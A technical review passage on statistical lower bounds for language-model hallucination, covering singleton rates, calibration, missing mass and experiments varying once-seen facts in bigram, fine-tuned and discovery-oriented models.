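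This is an average over the possible birthdays, and the model might be lucky in a particular world. Luck matters little if there are many unseen questions and each makes up little of the source. Kalai and colleagues show that unseen questions are nearly always rare in the source, because a frequent one would have come up in training. With a million training examples, there is less than a 1% chance that any answer making up more than about 1 in 51,000 of the source's examples is missing from the data.

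Finally, Theorem 1 doubles the misclassification rate. Twice half the missing mass is the missing mass itself, which is close to the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability over the choice of correct answers and training examples, any training method gives a model with:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|wrong| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |wrong| is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The penalty of 300/364 that made the 2024 theorem useless for birthdays is now 2/364. The penalty is smaller because the newer proof assumes independent answers, so good luck on one person tends to cancel bad luck on another, which Markov's inequality doesn't take into account.

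The error rate is a share of all responses, including abstentions. Suppose a training set has no IDKs, and a developer adds one IDK example for every birthday statement. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 10% because N has doubled. But a model that abstains as often as its new training data will give a date only half the time, so errors in 10% of all responses are still errors in 20% of the dates it gives. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that removing errors from the training text and including abstentions wouldn't get rid of most hallucinations in pretrained models.

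### The floor in numbers

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the bound is:

error rate ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 1,000 examples the theorem gives no information, and the floor rises above zero only at about 330,000. At a million examples it is 8%, well short of the 20% in the paper's illustration. The familiar statement that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors leaves out all the correction terms. This is fair for very large N, although the 2/364 term still keeps the provable floor at about 19.5%.

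As before, N here counts only statements of birthdays, not all the documents in a training set.

Most of the gap at a million examples arises because Kalai and colleagues replace several square roots of logarithms with larger but simpler expressions to get a short result. With the inequalities from before this step, the sampling term falls from 0.118 to about 0.027 and the floor rises from 8% to about 17%. So I wouldn't take the 8% floor as a prediction that base models trained on a million birthday statements could have an error rate that low.

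Imperfect calibration lowers the floor point for point. At 100 million examples, a δ of 0.05 would reduce it from 18% to 13%.

### A model that reaches the floor

Kalai and colleagues show that a much higher floor can't be proved under the same assumptions, by describing an algorithm whose error rate is about as low as the theorem allows. The algorithm stores the answer to every question answered in the training data, even if the answer appears only once. For these questions, it gives the stored answer or abstains, each as often as the source does. For an unseen question, it also abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random.

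This model is perfectly calibrated in the sense of the theorem. For an unseen birthday, all 365 dates have the same probability, at most 1/365, so none is above the threshold, and together they have the same probability as the one correct date has in the source. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies:

error rate ≤ singleton rate × 364/365 + 13/√N

The factor of 364/365 allows for lucky guesses. For a singleton rate of 20%, this ceiling is about 21% with a million training examples and 20% with 100 million. The floor at 100 million is 18%, so the two bounds are close for large training sets.

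Kalai and Vempala used a similar construction in 2024 to show that their own floor couldn't be much higher. Their model puts a total probability equal to the singleton rate on unseen statements and spreads the rest evenly over the facts in the training data. It would state an obscure person's birthday as often as Einstein's, and Kalai and Vempala say it isn't a good language model. But it hallucinates at no more than the singleton rate, and with enough training data it is close to calibrated.

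In both constructions, every error is about something absent from the training data. The 2025 algorithm always has the right date for the woman whose birthday appears in a single obituary, and it makes mistakes only on people like her brother, whose birthdays never appear in the data.

A model that doesn't store singletons would do worse than this. In the power-law example from the previous section, the next birthday statement had a 20% chance of being about a person who wasn't in the training data and a 10% chance of being about one who appeared there once. If the source always gives a date, the algorithm that stores everything would be wrong about 20% of the time. If it instead stored only the birthdays that appeared at least twice and guessed at random on the others, it would still be calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but it would be wrong about 30% of the time. Both models satisfy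 the bound. The extra ten percentage points come entirely from birthdays that were in the training data, and the proof does not imply that a model will make these errors.

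## What the theorems leave out

The algorithm that reaches the lower bound on hallucination memorizes all its training data and guesses uniformly about the rest. Other models could have the same knowledge but handle the questions they can't answer differently. Comparing them with this algorithm shows what the calibration term δ does.

### Three models with the same knowledge

Suppose 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and every answer in the data is a date, never IDK. Three models have stored every birthday in the data, so each answers the other 80% of questions correctly. When asked about an unseen birthday, the first picks one of the 365 dates at random, the second abstains, and the third always answers "1 January".

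To get δ, we take the responses that the model rates above 1/364 and compare their share of the model's output with their share of the source's:

| On unseen birthdays, the model | Share of the model's responses | Share of the source's responses | δ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guesses evenly | 80% | 80% | 0 | 19.9% |
| abstains | 100% | 80% | 0.2 | 0% |
| says "1 January" | 100% | 80.05% | 0.2 | 19.9% |

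The first model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so only the stored birthdays count. The second puts all its probability on IDK, which the source never gives. The third puts all its probability on one date, which is right for about one unseen person in 365.

For the first model, the theorem gives a floor of about 19.5%. For the other two, δ cancels the floor, yet the second makes no errors and the third makes as many as the first. Miscalibration is therefore necessary for a low error rate but not sufficient. The third model is plausible because developers can set a model to give its most probable answer every time, and a model with nearly even probabilities would then always give whichever date was slightly more probable.

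Abstaining more often lowers the error rate and raises δ by the same amount. A model that abstains half the time on unseen birthdays, and otherwise guesses evenly, has an error rate of about 10% and a δ of 0.1. Pretraining discourages abstaining because it raises the loss. If the model abstains 99% of the time, the true date gets a probability of 1 in 36,500 instead of 1 in 365, which adds ln(100), or 4.6, to the loss on each of these questions.

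The abstaining model is miscalibrated only when compared with text that always states a date. It reliably distinguishes the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues propose a different standard for assistants, "behavioral calibration", under which a model should answer only if its confidence meets the threshold set in the question's instructions. At any threshold above 1/365, the abstaining model meets this standard and the "1 January" model doesn't.

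The theorem also doesn't determine which questions the model gets wrong. A fourth model could abstain on every unseen birthday but, for each person in its training data, give the right date 75% of the time and a random wrong one 25% of the time. Its responses above the threshold would be correct dates (60% of its output) and abstentions (20%). Together these make up 80% of its output and 80% of the source, so δ is 0. The error rate is 20%, and all the errors are about people in the training data. This model satisfies the 2025 theorem just as well as the even guesser does, although it is miscalibrated under the 2024 theorem's stricter definition and nobody would expect training to produce it.

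### The dispute over inevitability

Both papers deny that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala note that developers already use post-training to reduce hallucinations, at the cost of some calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it replies IDK to any question that its database and calculator can't answer. This program never hallucinates, but it would be very poor at predicting text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which under their theorem means well-calibrated base models that face a substantial missing mass.

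Part of the dispute is about what "inevitable" means. Kalai and Vempala point out that language models commonly give every possible string some probability above zero, so such a model will sooner or later produce a falsehood. This hardly matters if the probability of a falsehood is tiny, so they set out to bound the hallucination rate. *Innovation* lists several other arguments for inevitability, including a 2025 paper by Wu, Grama and Szpankowski that doesn't assume calibration, and work by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli based on the theory of what programs can compute. Suzuki and colleagues answered arguments based on that theory in a 2025 paper, accepting in its title that hallucinations are inevitable but adding that they "can be made statistically negligible".

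A separate line of theory is about breadth, meaning how much of the full range of valid outputs a model can produce, rather than calibration. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied an algorithm that sees only valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones that are also valid. They showed that it can eventually succeed, even though it may never be able to identify the language. Later work found that for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or lack breadth, as the database program does.

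*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) quantifies both hallucination and breadth, measuring breadth by density, roughly the share of the language that the output covers. For any hallucination rate above zero and any density up to one half, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate and density. No algorithm can achieve a higher density on that collection, even by hallucinating more, or a lower hallucination rate, even by covering less. The languages are specially constructed and the result doesn't involve singletons, so it can't be used to predict the share of birthdays a model will get wrong. But it does show that limits on reducing hallucination can arise without rare facts.

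Researchers have also found that a model's probabilities and internal states partly reveal when it is making something up. Post-training might use these signals to turn the even guesser into the abstaining model, but they don't help a model that keeps imitating its source. Kalai and Vempala argue that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text, because text about lunches is full of details that no reader could know in advance.

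### What happens when an assumption fails

The usual defense of the theorems' simplifications, that reality is harder and so real error rates should be higher, is right for only some of the assumptions.

Kalai and colleagues assume that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. They call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher without it. But the minimum error rate can rise or fall. If only 5% of users' questions concern people missing from the data, the even guesser will be wrong about 5% of the time, despite a missing mass of 20%. If users mostly ask about themselves and their relatives, it could easily be wrong more than half the time.

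The case for a small δ is also weaker when people ask a different mix of questions from the one in the training text. Theorem 1 holds for any mix, but pretraining reduces the loss only on the training mix, so a model may be well calibrated on that mix and poorly calibrated on what people ask. Some questions have no true answer, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a prompt that asks a model to continue a list of the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami".

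The 2025 theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording. Dropping that assumption needn't change the floor on the error rate, since the 2024 theorem allows many wordings and its bound still starts from the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when facts have several wordings, but they don't prove it. Actual errors may well rise, since a model can fail to connect two differently worded pages that give the same birthday.

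The larger problem is that the model then has to be calibrated over meanings, whereas pretraining adjusts the probabilities of tokens. Kalai and Vempala note that the old trigram models were naturally calibrated token by token, so token-level calibration is evidently not enough. They also warn that measuring calibration over meanings may be impractical in a real model.

Clues about unseen facts can lower the minimum error rate, but weak clues lower it only slightly. A person's birth year, for example, is easier to guess if their first name was popular for only a decade or their profession is one that people enter late in life. Suppose a test asks for birth years, with 80 possible answers, and 20% of the questions concern unseen people. If a model guesses evenly among the 80 years for those people, it will get 19.75% of all questions wrong. If clues narrow each case to ten equally likely years,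 the figure falls to 18%, and with two years left it falls to 10%.

They make a large difference to what Theorem 2 can prove. With ten candidate years there are nine wrong answers, so the term 2/|wrong| is 22 percentage points and wipes out a floor of 20%. Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × misclassification rate

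C is the smallest number of choices for any question, and the misclassification rate is measured at the threshold that makes it lowest. Treating the unseen questions as coin tosses makes that rate 10%. With ten candidate years, the lower bound on the error rate is therefore 2 × 0.9 × 10%, or 18%, which is exactly the even guesser's error rate. This theorem has no δ term. In the earlier example, miscalibration could bring the error rate to zero only because the model was allowed to abstain.

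When the candidate answers aren't equally likely, a model that imitates its source is wrong more often than necessary. If clues leave three possible years with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, a model that guesses in those proportions is wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one that always picks the most likely year.

The 2024 theorem is less useful when there are clues, because they violate regularity. Kalai and Vempala say that with many "predictable eaters" the correction for irregularity becomes prohibitively large, and that models might then hallucinate less. Facts can also overlap. If the training data include a report that a woman had lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten there at some point, even if that statement appears in no document. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* drops strict regularity for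 this kind of reason and allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others.

Errors in the training data raise the model's error rate. If 2% of the birthday statements in the data are wrong, and the model repeats wrong dates at the same rate, that adds 1.6 points (2% of the remaining 80%) to the 20% from unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues don't treat this case formally, but they cite studies in which models reproduce errors from their training data.

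Errors can also distort the count of singletons. If one web page has a typo in Einstein's birthday, the wrong date counts as another statement that appears once under the 2024 definition. Under the 2025 definition, singletons are questions that appear once. Einstein's birthday comes up far more often than that, so the typo doesn't change the count.

The independence assumption matters mostly for estimating the floor. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and that the world changes, but argue that calibrated models would hallucinate even in an ideal, unchanging world. This is a good argument that a floor exists, but it doesn't justify a particular number. The central step of the 2025 proof only requires that the data carry no information about the missing answers. Singletons measure how many answers are missing only if the examples are independent, so copied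 pages can make the estimated floor too low and heavy filtering can make it too high, even though the true missing mass doesn't change. Change over time, however, adds actual errors. People who become well known after developers collect the text are missing from it, and the singletons in the old text can't be used to estimate how many of them there will be.

The 2024 theorem also assumes that each document contains at most one fact. Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might make models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their bound wouldn't apply. Long answers raise the error rate if we follow Kalai and colleagues in counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error. A biography with five independent facts, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, contains at least one error 67% of the time. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of error would be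 a more natural measure for long answers.

Finally, many assistants can search the web, so they may still find a birthday that is missing from their training data. *Innovation* suggests treating the model and its search tool as one system whose data include everything the tool can retrieve. The missing mass is then the share of questions whose answers are in neither the training data nor the sources the tool can search, so it should be smaller. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that when a search finds nothing, the usual tests still reward guessing.

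### Facts that appear many times

Kalai and Vempala apply their theorem separately to each type of fact. They suppose that half of posts about who ate what and where might appear only once in the training data, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements of that type. They expect hardly any article titles to appear only once, except those of papers a day or so old. The theorem's minimum hallucination rate for titles is therefore close to zero, so invented references must have another cause.

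A database compiled entirely from the training text would help a model with article titles, which the text contains but the model has failed to reproduce, but not with a birthday missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala also think that changes to pretraining might be enough to fix invented references, without post-training.

The same difficulty arises with one of the main examples in the 2025 paper, in which Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. A dissertation title is arbitrary in their sense, but it probably appears in several places, such as library catalogs and its author's list of publications. If so, the floor for unseen facts doesn't account for these answers.

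A model that is too limited for its task will make errors however much data it has, and the more general theorem covers this case. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The model uses only the two preceding words, "out of", so it gives both prompts the same completion, or the same mix of completions. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only choices, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often each sentence appears in its training data. Large modern models don't have this limitation. Whether they fail to retain facts they have seen only once or a few times has to be tested by experiment.

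### Probability on unseen statements

In *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination*, Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. To answer, they use a simpler property, innovation. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them.

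This measure distinguishes between models that δ does not. If we treat each answer as a statement about a person, the even guesser and the "1 January" model both have an innovation rate of 20%. The abstaining model has a rate of zero, because IDK is not a claim about anyone. In this example, each model's innovation rate is almost the same as its error rate.

Das and Srivastava work within the 2024 framework and keep its sparsity assumption, which here means that the source contains at most K true statements, far fewer than the number of unseen statements. They also keep the half of the regularity assumption that makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true, but drop the half about equal expected frequencies.

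One direction of their existence result is immediate. The training data contain no falsehoods, so a model that produces one must be innovating. For the other direction, pick any unseen statement that the model gives some probability. At most K statements are true, so the chance that this one is true is at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. An innovating model therefore hallucinates with probability at least:

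1 − K / |unseen statements|

For birthdays, the probability that the model's hallucination rate is above zero is about 99.7%, but that rate could still be tiny. Das and Srivastava also show that a perfectly calibrated model must innovate if there is any missing mass, so calibration leads to hallucination by making the model innovate. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops innovating, as the abstaining model does but the "1 January" model does not.

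Their main bound on the rate holds with probability at least 1 − γ, for any γ larger than K / |unseen statements|:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (γ × |unseen statements|))

For lunches, with a million false statements for each true one, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones, with 99% confidence. For birthdays the figure is about 73%, so an innovation rate of 20% gives a floor of 14.5% on the hallucination rate. This assumes that the unseen statements are about equally likely, which is nearly true if the data cover only a small share of people. If the data cover half of them, correcting for irregularity lowers the floor to about 9%. That is still better than the 2024 theorem, which gives no floor for birthdays at this confidence. But the comparison favors the newer bound, because it starts from the model's innovation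 rate, which the 2024 theorem must derive from the missing mass.

Das and Srivastava identify two situations in which the earlier bounds are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing. Without the assumption about equal frequencies, the 2024 bound is vacuous once the number of training documents exceeds |unseen statements| / K − 1, which is about 363 for birthdays. Even with the assumption, the bound is vacuous if the required chance of failure is below 2K / |unseen statements|, which for birthdays means requiring more than about 99.45% confidence.

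They fill the second gap with a bound that holds with the same high probability as the existence result:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate / (K + 1)

The argument is that a model must either spread out the probability it gives to unseen statements or concentrate it. If no unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, the true ones, of which there are at most K, get at most K/(K + 1) of it, so at least 1/(K + 1) goes to falsehoods. If some unseen statement gets more than 1/(K + 1), it is almost certainly false. With a million true statements and an innovation rate of 20%, the resulting floor is only one falsehood in five million outputs.

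The same divisor appears in their bound relating innovation to missing mass. The innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration. For a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, this is again one in five million, which even a tiny miscalibration cancels. So the new results show, under weaker assumptions, that calibrated models must hallucinate and that a larger training set doesn't make the guarantee disappear. But they don't recover the claim that made the birthday prediction interesting, that the hallucination rate is close to the missing mass.

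The framework also has an unusual notion of truth. It treats a statement as a fact only if the source could produce it, so if the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. The framework assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so it leaves out systematic facts, such as the rules of arithmetic that let a model correctly add two numbers it has never seen together.

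Das and Srivastava tested their ideas on n-gram models, which generalize the trigram by choosing each word based on the previous n − 1. On invented records of people's names, birth dates, employers and so on, the innovation rate and the hallucination rate were identical. They say this was to be expected because the records have no pattern from which a model could work out an unseen one. They then trained models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 customer reviews, and had a human and four language models judge the output. The two rates stayed close. But the judges decided only whether each text was, or could be, a review, so this result is better evidence about fluency than about truth.

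## Experiments that vary the share of once-seen facts

The theorems set a minimum hallucination rate but don't predict how often a real model will hallucinate. To measure that, researchers can choose the singleton rate themselves, train a model and count its false statements. Miao and Kearns (2025) describe their study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, as the first to do this systematically. The journal version, published in February 2026, uses fewer film records and adds larger language models, so some numbers differ between versions.

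### Film records with a chosen singleton rate

Each fact is a film record from the IMDb database that lists an actor, a costar, the film, its director, its genre and its year. The 2025 version uses 20,000 of these records and the journal version uses 10,000. Any combination of such details that matches none of the records counts as a hallucination.

To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns give each record a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, a power law in which most records get few copies and some get very many. In the 2025 version, they then draw 5,000 training statements from these copies with replacement, so the draws are independent, as the estimator requires. A shape parameter determines how uneven the numbers of copies are. When it is 4, the numbers are fairly even and the singleton rate is about 80%. As the parameter falls toward 1, a few records fill more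 of the training set and the singleton rate drops to near zero.

The models are bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data contain nothing false, but a bigram model can still produce false statements by joining the first half of one record to the second half of another. Suppose two records share only a director, and one describes a comedy from 1994 and the other a thriller from 2003. After the director, the model has no information about which film it started with, so it picks "comedy" or "thriller" with equal probability, and half of its statements about this director's films are false.

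In the journal version, the hallucination rate of the bigram models rises from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate goes from 0% to 100%. The 2025 version shows a similar, roughly straight line that reaches about 45% at a singleton rate of 80%.

This fits the prediction, but when the Pareto distribution produces few singletons, a few records also dominate the training set. The model then repeatedly follows the same few paths and has little opportunity to mix records up. Miao and Kearns give much the same explanation. The line could therefore reflect the dominance of the most common records as much as the number of singletons.

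The experiments also included bell-shaped distributions, in which most records have a similar number of copies. The singleton rate stayed between about 70% and 90% whatever the average number of copies. This is expected, because 5,000 draws from 20,000 equally common records give a singleton rate of about 78%, whether each record has two copies or two hundred. Within this narrow range, the correlation with hallucination was much weaker, so the evidence for the line comes mostly from comparing very uneven training sets with fairly even ones.

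### Why a slope of one half fits the bound

A hallucination rate of 45% at a singleton rate of 80% is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate to get a lower bound on the hallucination rate. These numbers imply that miscalibration was at least 35 points, or about 25 points after allowing for the sampling term, 7/√n, which is about 10 points for 5,000 statements.

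Miao and Kearns could measure miscalibration directly because they had set the true frequencies themselves. It was low when the singleton rate was low and rose with it. If each extra point of singleton rate adds half a point of miscalibration, the lower bound on the hallucination rate rises by only half a point.

The bigram model is miscalibrated because it repeats training records too often. With a singleton rate of 80%, the source would produce a record from the training set only about 20% of the time. But about 55% of the model's statements were true, and nearly all of those were probably copies of training records, because a bigram model has no good way to produce a true record it has never seen. When Das and Srivastava repeated the n-gram experiment for *Innovation*, every statement that wasn't in the training data was false.

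Their replication also shows that the slope depends on the model. Models that looked at three or more previous items rarely produced anything outside the training data, so they hardly hallucinated. Miao and Kearns likewise found fewer hallucinations with longer contexts. The missing mass was the same for all these models, but those with longer contexts could complete a record without switching to another. They behave almost like the model that only repeats its training statements, which can avoid hallucinating despite the bound because it is badly calibrated.

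We therefore can't use the slope of one half to predict another model's hallucination rate. The experiments show that a simple model's hallucination rate can fall far below the singleton rate, but they do little to confirm the theorem, which is already proved for any setting that meets its assumptions.

### Larger language models

The 2025 version includes a test with Gemini, a Google model that accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. Miao and Kearns made up a million statements about people with invented names who discuss a secret message found in a cave. Each statement had a random ten-digit number for the day and a random string of characters for the message. They put a sample of these statements in the prompt and had Gemini produce new ones. Over 100 rounds, hallucinations increased as the singleton rate rose from 10% to 90%. With bell-shaped frequencies, the singleton rate again stayed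 between 70% and 90%, and they found no relationship between it and hallucinations.

This test didn't change Gemini's training, and all the facts were in its prompt. It measured how a model imitates a list it is given, which may differ from how it reproduces facts learned in training. With random strings, a new statement also has almost no chance of being true, so the hallucination rate is practically the share of the output that Gemini didn't copy.

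The journal version's fine-tuning experiments address the question more directly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large on invented biographies. The biographies included birth dates, and their singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Google released the T5 family of models in 2019, and OpenAI released the GPT-2 family the same year. The four models have about 60 million to 770 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

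Miao and Kearns found no stable coefficients across the models, so a formula fitted to one model to relate hallucination to the singleton rate and miscalibration won't be accurate for another. This is compatible with the theorem, which only sets a minimum hallucination rate, but it means we can't calculate the error rate just by counting singletons, as some retellings suggest.

### Repeating some examples on purpose

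If miscalibration lowers the bound, a developer might reduce hallucinations by miscalibrating a model in the right way. Miao and Kearns tried this by giving some training examples extra weight.

In the 2025 bigram experiments, researchers counted some of the 5,000 training statements twice, starting with 312 and adding more until they had doubled them all. Miscalibration jumped with the first 312, and hallucination fell. The largest reductions in hallucination, of up to 50%, were in training sets with many once-seen facts. When every statement was counted twice, both measures returned to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

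In the example of the two films that share a director, suppose we repeat the comedy until it appears ten times in the training set, while the thriller still appears once. The model now starts with the comedy's actor 10 times out of 11, and after the director it outputs "comedy" equally often. It mixes up the records only when the actor comes from one film and the genre from the other, which happens 17% of the time.

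We could also give the model the first actor in a record and let it complete the rest:

| | Each record appears once | The comedy appears ten times |
|---|---|---|
| False statements when the model picks the film | 50% | 17% |
| Correct completions for the comedy | 50% | 91% |
| Correct completions for the thriller | 50% | 9% |
| Correct completions, average of the two films | 50% | 50% |

In free generation, where the model chooses its own subject, hallucination falls by two thirds, mainly because the model now writes about the comedy nearly all the time. In prompted recall, where the prompt sets the subject, the model is no better on average, and it gets the thriller wrong much more often than before.

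A neural network has more capacity than a bigram model, so it might learn the comedy better without getting worse at the thriller. But repetition can't teach it about a film that isn't in the training data. The 2024 theorem is about free generation, whereas people mostly ask assistants about subjects they choose themselves.

The best result in the fine-tuning experiments came from T5-small at a singleton rate of 27.65%, where repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in fine-tuning cut hallucination by about 40%. If the other examples appear once, the repeated ones make up about a third of the training data in that pass, so the intervention is stronger than "5%" suggests.

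In the GPT-2 models, however, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, and late repetition made it worse. Miao and Kearns argue that developers should reconsider how aggressively they remove duplicates from training data, and might put some copies back in during post-training. The idea seems worth testing, but the two families of models gave opposite results for late repetition, so a developer can't tell from these experiments what to do with a third. Tests should also measure prompted recall separately, including on the examples that weren't repeated.

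All four models are small and old by current standards. They had also been pretrained before the experiment began, so the biographies were a small addition to their earlier training. The facts in the biographies were invented rather than taken from real text.

The journal version lists Kalai and Vempala, who proved the 2024 theorem, as its reviewers, and the acknowledgments in the 2025 version mention helpful discussions with Kalai. Both men are well qualified to check an experiment on their own theorem, but they also have an interest in the result, so repetitions by other groups are more valuable than usual.

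These experiments have so far mostly reused the bigram design. Besides Das and Srivastava's, there is one in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which studies a training method that limits how much any single example can influence the model. It replaces the films with invented statements about a person, a food and a place. Combining 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places gives 25,000 possible statements, of which the researchers designate 2,000 as true. Each model generates 3,000 statements. For the intervention, the researchers add ten copies of selected training facts.

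In this setup, 8% of all possible statements are true, so a random combination has a fair chance of being right, unlike in Kalai and Vempala's lunch example. There are only 11.5 false statements for each true one, too few for the 2024 theorem to guarantee anything at 99% confidence. The setup can still show how repetition and private training affect a bigram model, but it doesn't test whether the singleton rate predicts errors in larger models.

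### People left out of pretraining

No published study seems to have tested the birthday claim directly, by pretraining several models from scratch on collections that differ only in their singleton rates and then asking each model about people missing from its collection. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) comes closest. It pretrained models on invented biographies and isolated errors on unseen facts by testing the models on 16,000 people left out of the training data, but it didn't vary the singleton rate.

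During training, the models became overconfident about people who were not in their training data, favoring some answers without any basis. Their miscalibration was much milder than that of the model that always outputs "1 January", but it likewise made their answers no more accurate.

The models were still less confident about unseen people than about people in their training data. The researchers conclude that such hallucinations should be detectable to some extent.

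### The frontier of possible truths

In the experiments so far, a statement that wasn't in the training data was usually a mistake. But scientists may want a model to propose statements that nobody has written down. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Arda Uzunoglu and colleagues apply the theory of missing mass to this case. They define a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data, so it has to come from the same missing mass as the facts that a model fails to guess.

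Under the 2024 assumptions, any particular new statement is almost certainly false, which leaves almost no room for discoveries. In chemistry, though, someone who knows many existing compounds can tell that some new formulas are far more plausible than others.

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into two groups. Most are arbitrary and follow the old assumptions. The rest form a frontier of possible truths, statements that are plausible given the training data but could be true or false. The probability that a frontier statement is true lies between α and β.

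If each frontier statement has probability p of being true, the expected ratio of a model's discoveries to its hallucinations on the frontier is therefore p/(1 − p). This is one discovery per hallucination when p = 1/2, and one per nine hallucinations when p = 1/10. If the probabilities vary between α and β, the ratio must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

A model can improve its ratio by sticking to the safest candidates, but these are also the closest to what is already known, which Uzunoglu and colleagues describe as incremental science. More ambitious guesses have a worse ratio.

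They also prove bounds on how much of a model's output we should expect to be discoveries. For a large training set in which falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, these are approximately:

α × (1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration) ≤ discoveries ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration)

Here ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost nothing is true. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, the singleton rate is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. Then between 1% and 6% of the output should be discoveries. The proof also assumes that the model never gives a frontier statement and a training statement probabilities close enough to put them in the same calibration group.

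So a higher singleton rate should allow more discoveries as well as more hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the bounds can't be used to calculate a number for any real science. Their experiments test only the direction of the effect.

### Singletons and discoveries in two sciences

The first test is in materials science. A model gets the chemical elements in a material, some of its properties and a description of its crystal structure that leaves out the names of the atoms, and must give the exact formula. Training examples come from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and test examples are formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The second test is in genomics. A model gets a 200-base stretch of DNA and must find the single edit that produces a specified change in its activity in three types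 of human cell.

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. Both models' knowledge cutoffs precede the publication of the test data. They built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The first stage of fine-tuning used 10,000 examples for materials and 20,000 for DNA, with three separate samples at each rate. The second stage used another 4,000 examples with reasoning that Claude Opus 5 wrote from the correct answers.

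In both sciences and for both models, discoveries increased with the singleton rate. This was true after each stage of training, whether a model gave one answer or sixteen. For gpt-oss-20b after the second stage, these are the shares of materials for which at least one of sixteen answers was exactly right:

| Singleton rate | With the crystal structure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
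| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain from one end of the range to the other is 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1) with the structure and 6.7 (standard error 1.8) without it. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range. Going from 0% to 50% adds just over one percentage point in either column, which is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure.

The definition of a singleton here differs slightly from the one in the earlier experiments. For materials, a singleton is a set of elements that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide both consist of hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set that contains each of them once has two formulas that appear once but no singletons. For DNA, a singleton is a sequence that doesn't overlap with any other training sequence by more than 150 bases. In both cases, raising the singleton rate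 mainly means replacing related examples with unrelated ones.

More varied training data might help a model for reasons unrelated to missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues address this with training sets of 10,000 materials that always cover the same 5,000 sets of elements. Discoveries still increased as the singleton rate went from 0% to 40%, so the number of different element sets can't be the whole explanation. But the number of examples per set also changed, from two for every set at 0% to one for 4,000 sets and six for the other 1,000 at 40%. The extra discoveries might come from the singletons, as Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude, or from what the model learns by seeing six materials made of the same elements.

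The theory's mechanism also doesn't match the main test very well. In the theory, a higher singleton rate leads to more discoveries because the model produces more new statements. But 98–99% of gpt-oss-20b's answers on the test materials were new at every singleton rate, so that share could hardly rise. Instead, a larger share of the new answers was correct at higher singleton rates. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test data. The theorem is about further draws from the same source, whereas about 72% of the test materials have a combination of elements that appears nowhere in the training data.

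The results match the theory better for held-out materials from the same 2024 copy of the database. For these materials, a higher singleton rate led to more new answers, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased. This is the paper's clearest support for the theory, although the theorems concern models that generate statements freely, while each prompt in this experiment specified what the model should look for.

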